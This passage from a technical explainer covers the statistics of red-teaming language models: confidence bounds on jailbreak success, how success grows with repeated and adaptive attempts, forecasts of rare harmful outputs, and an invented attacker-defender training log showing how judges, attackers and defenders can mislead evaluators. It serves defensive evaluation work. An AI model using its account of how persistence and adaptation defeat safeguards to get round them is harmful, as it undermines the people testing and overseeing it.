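where m is the number of attacks in each group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With 30 templates, ten attacks per template and ρ = 0.5, 300 attacks are worth about 55, and the bound rises from 1% to 5.3%. A clean test can't reveal ρ, because every outcome is the same. The team has to estimate it on a weaker model that the attacks sometimes break.

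Even 300 independent attacks represent only the source they came from. Suppose 70% of real attacks resemble the tested ones and 30% use other methods. The clean result limits the overall rate to

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 100% = 30.7%

More attacks of the same kind can reduce only the first term. Nasr and colleagues broke published defences with new attackers, which showed that the second term can be large in practice.

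A team can also estimate the chance that the next trial will reveal a type of failure nobody has seen. If 300 random sessions contain six types of failure that each occurred exactly once, a standard estimate is 6/300, or 2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on this chance that stays valid no matter when the team stops testing. The bound applies only to the population of sessions the team samples from, and attackers don't choose their prompts at random from ordinary use.

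### From one attempt to many

A 1% success rate can be a serious weakness if attackers can try again. With k independent attempts at a goal, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A clean test of 300 single attempts can't rule this out.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) caution in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that the formula may not describe adaptive attacks or goals that differ in difficulty. For example, if each attempt has a 1% chance of success on every goal, 200 attempts per goal will achieve about 87% of the goals. If every attempt succeeds on 1% of goals and fails on the rest, the average success rate is the same, but 200 attempts per goal will still achieve only 1%.

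Adaptation usually helps the attacker. Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker that made independent attempts with one that made the same number of queries in sequence and could learn from each answer. The sequential attacker succeeded more often, especially with many queries.

Repeated sampling can expose failures even without a jailbreak. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 plain harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at every step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. An automatic judge scored these answers, and each extra sample was another chance for it to label a harmless answer as harmful, so some of the increase may be false alarms.

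A team can avoid the repeated-attempt formula by counting each goal as one trial. If an attacker gets 200 tries at each of 300 goals and never succeeds, the 1% bound applies to the share of such goals the attacker could achieve within 200 tries. But this test takes 60,000 attempts instead of 300, so teams may be tempted to run fewer and extrapolate.

### Extending the curve

Suppose a team has made 100 attempts at each goal and wants to estimate how likely it is that at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed. The simplest method puts each goal's observed success rate into the repeated-attempt formula. This treats any goal with no successes so far as impossible to achieve, so it tends to underestimate the risk.

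Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead assume that success rates vary between goals according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The forecast for N attempts, based on n attempts, is then

success at N ≈ 1 − (1 − success at n) × (n / N)^α

The team estimates α from the number of successes on each goal. If attacks have succeeded on 40% of goals after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.6 × 0.1^0.3, or 70%.

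Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, this method's forecasts from 100 attempts missed the measured rate at 1,000 attempts by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text did worse than a trained attacker on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the 15th.

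Longer extrapolations are less reliable. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, ran up to 10,000 attempts per prompt and found that the exponent α rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. A power law fitted to the early attempts would therefore underestimate later success. Biroli's alternative uses five fitted parameters to describe how prompts differ and how much each variation of a prompt helps. Beyond 100 attempts, its forecasts of the share of prompts still unbroken were typically off by a factor of 1.2, while the beta method's were off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and about 2 on another.

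The end of the curve can also be misleading. Once only the hardest prompt remains unbroken, the rest of the curve depends on that prompt alone and approaches 100% exponentially fast. Biroli attributes the change of shape reported in earlier work to this effect. A larger set of prompts would delay the effect.

These methods assume that no attempt uses the results of earlier ones. An adaptive attack does use them, and it can make almost no progress before improving rapidly, as the attack on Data Sentinel did. A curve fitted to its early attempts wouldn't predict that jump. For these attacks, a team should plot success against total compute, including the attacker's own training and model calls. It should then run the attack at the largest compute budget it is worried about instead of extrapolating from smaller budgets.

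### Forecasting the worst prompt in deployment

Risk also grows after release because users send prompts that nobody tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast, from a small test in which nothing went wrong, how dangerous the worst of these prompts will be.

They start with each test prompt's elicitation probability, meaning the chance that a sampled answer shows the harmful behaviour. This can be measurable even when every answer in the test was safe. They convert each probability p into a score:

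ψ = −log(−log p)

They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extending the line gives a forecast for rarer prompts.

To illustrate the calculation with two points, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its earlier value. If the line is straight, it shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast is therefore 10^−2.67, or about 1 in 460, for the worst of 10,000 prompts, and 10^−1.78, or about 1 in 60, for the worst of 100,000.

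Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

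Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the method's forecasts of whether the highest probability would exceed 50% were correct three quarters of the time. Jones and colleagues assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt.

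Angell and colleagues estimate the probability that a model gives any harmful answer, rather than one fixed sentence. They shift the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the difference. If the unsafe version writes a harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, that answer counts as a thousandth of a success. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000, but it needs access to the model's weights. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using such direct estimates as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecast.

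Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary paraphrases can greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. On one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5-7B had an estimated 0.02% chance of answering harmfully, but a 45% chance on the worst of 25 paraphrases. A clean result on one wording is therefore weak evidence about others.

The forecast did worse on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested it on user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the model's answer began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. This may be because the highest scores curve upwards, away from the line, or because the test lacks a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in 10,000 uses a new jailbreak, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment with a million prompts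 will contain about 100.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model to make the forecast more accurate. In their two main tests, this reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60. But this training can fail silently. In one run without their usual safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the model's highest probability of leaking a password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

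### One training log from start to finish

Suppose an attacker and a defender train together for five rounds, and in each round the attacker makes one attempt at each of 300 goals. This invented log shows the results:

| Round | Training attack success | Benign refusals | Effective strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 4% | 6 |
| 2 | 25% | 5% | 5 |
| 3 | 13% | 6% | 4 |
| 4 | 6% | 8% | 3 |
| 5 | 3% | 9% | 2 |

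After round 5, a held-out attacker succeeds on 35% of the same goals.

The team should check the counts first, because that needs no new data. Successes fell from 120 to 9, which is far too large a drop to be chance. Both attackers had one try per goal, so the gap between 3% and 35% is real. If the number of tries had differed, the team would have to rerun the comparison with equal numbers, because a 3% success rate per try gives 35% per goal over 14 independent tries. The team should also check that the training attacker was still writing valid attacks. If it wasn't, the team should repair it and rerun the round.

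Next, the judge may have become worse at recognising harm. A second judge can rescore the saved answers, and people can label a sample of those that the training judge passed. Suppose they read 200 of the 291 passed answers from round 5 and find no harmful ones. By the 3/n rule, up to 1.5% of passed answers could still be harmful, so harmful answers make up at most about 4.5% of the round's total. A decline in the judge's accuracy therefore can't explain the fall from 40%. If people had found 40 harmful answers, the estimate for the whole round would be about 22%. The team would then need to replace the judge, rescore every round and resume training from a checkpoint saved before the judge got worse.

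The defender may also be refusing more of everything. Refusals of benign prompts rose by only five points, but those prompts may look nothing like the attacks. The team therefore writes 200 harmless prompts in the style of the attacker's two remaining strategies. If the defender also refused about 9% of these, general caution couldn't explain much of the fall. If its refusal rate on them instead rose from 6% in round 1 to 30% in round 5, it has partly learned to refuse a style of prompt, and the team should add harmless prompts in that style to the training data.

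The loss of strategies suggests that the attacker has become weaker. To test this, the team plays the saved attackers against the saved defenders:

| | Round 1 attacker | Round 5 attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 defender | 40% | 18% |
| Round 5 defender | 14% | 3% |

Against the round 1 defender, the latest attacker succeeds less than half as often as the first one did, so the attacker has gotten worse. The first attacker's success rate against the defender has fallen from 40% to 14%, so the defender has also improved. The training curve combined both changes, which made the defender's improvement look much larger than it was. The team should go back to an earlier attacker and reward it for using a wider range of strategies.

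If the round 5 attacker had beaten the round 1 defender 60% of the time, the attacker would have grown stronger, and the 3% would be good evidence of the defender's progress against it. If the round 1 attacker still beat the round 5 defender 40% of the time, the defender would lack lasting resistance to the first attacks, and the team should put them back into training.

The held-out attacker's 35% success rate also needs a baseline. If the same attacker succeeded on 50% of goals against the round 1 defender, then training has helped against unfamiliar attacks, but less than against familiar ones. A baseline of 90% would mean a large improvement, while 36% would mean no detectable improvement, since each rate has a standard error of about three points.

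The team can find out why the held-out attacker still succeeds by sorting its 105 successful attacks by strategy. If most use strategies that the training attacker abandoned, the natural fix is to restore those strategies. If most use methods that the training attacker never tried, the team needs to add a new kind of attacker. If 70 of the 105 use abandoned strategies, for example, the team should first restore the training attacker's variety, then retrain and check whether the other 35 attacks still succeed.

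The team can now say that the first attacker's success rate fell from 40% to 14%, the held-out attacker's fell from 50% to 35%, and refusals rose. It shouldn't report 3% as the model's attack success rate, and the model isn't ready for release.

### Which tests to run, and when

The following order runs roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

| Test | Main cost | When |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tries, invalid attacks, attacker refusals and repeated openings | Reading saved logs | Every round |
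| Second judge | One judge call per saved answer | Every round |
| Plain and jailbreak-like benign prompts | A few hundred answers | Every round |
| First and untrained attackers against the current defender | A few hundred attacks each | Every round |
| Human labels, including passed answers | A few hours of reading | Small sample every round, larger one before release |
| All saved attackers against all saved defenders | A few hundred attacks per pairing | Every few rounds and before release |
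| Perturbation sweeps or new probes, if training used an internal adversary | Many searches or new classifiers | Before release |
| Held-out adaptive attackers, also run on the original model | Hundreds of tries per goal | Before release |
| An attacker trained against the finished model, and human attackers | Another training run and paid testers | Before release |

A failure early in this order can invalidate the later results. For example, a broken judge makes every attack success rate that depends on it unreliable, so the team should repair the judge before trying a stronger attacker. The team can also run a small held-out attack every few rounds to catch overfitting early, but then needs a different attacker for the final test.

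Suppose the retrained model faces such an attacker on 300 new goals, with up to 200 adaptive tries at each, and the attacker never succeeds. If the goals are independent, the team can report with 95% confidence that this attacker would succeed on at most 1% of similar goals within 200 tries. The report should name the judge and give the refusal rates for both kinds of benign prompt. If the team changes the model afterwards, even to fix a single failure, it should repeat the release tests with goals and an attacker that it didn't use in making the fix.
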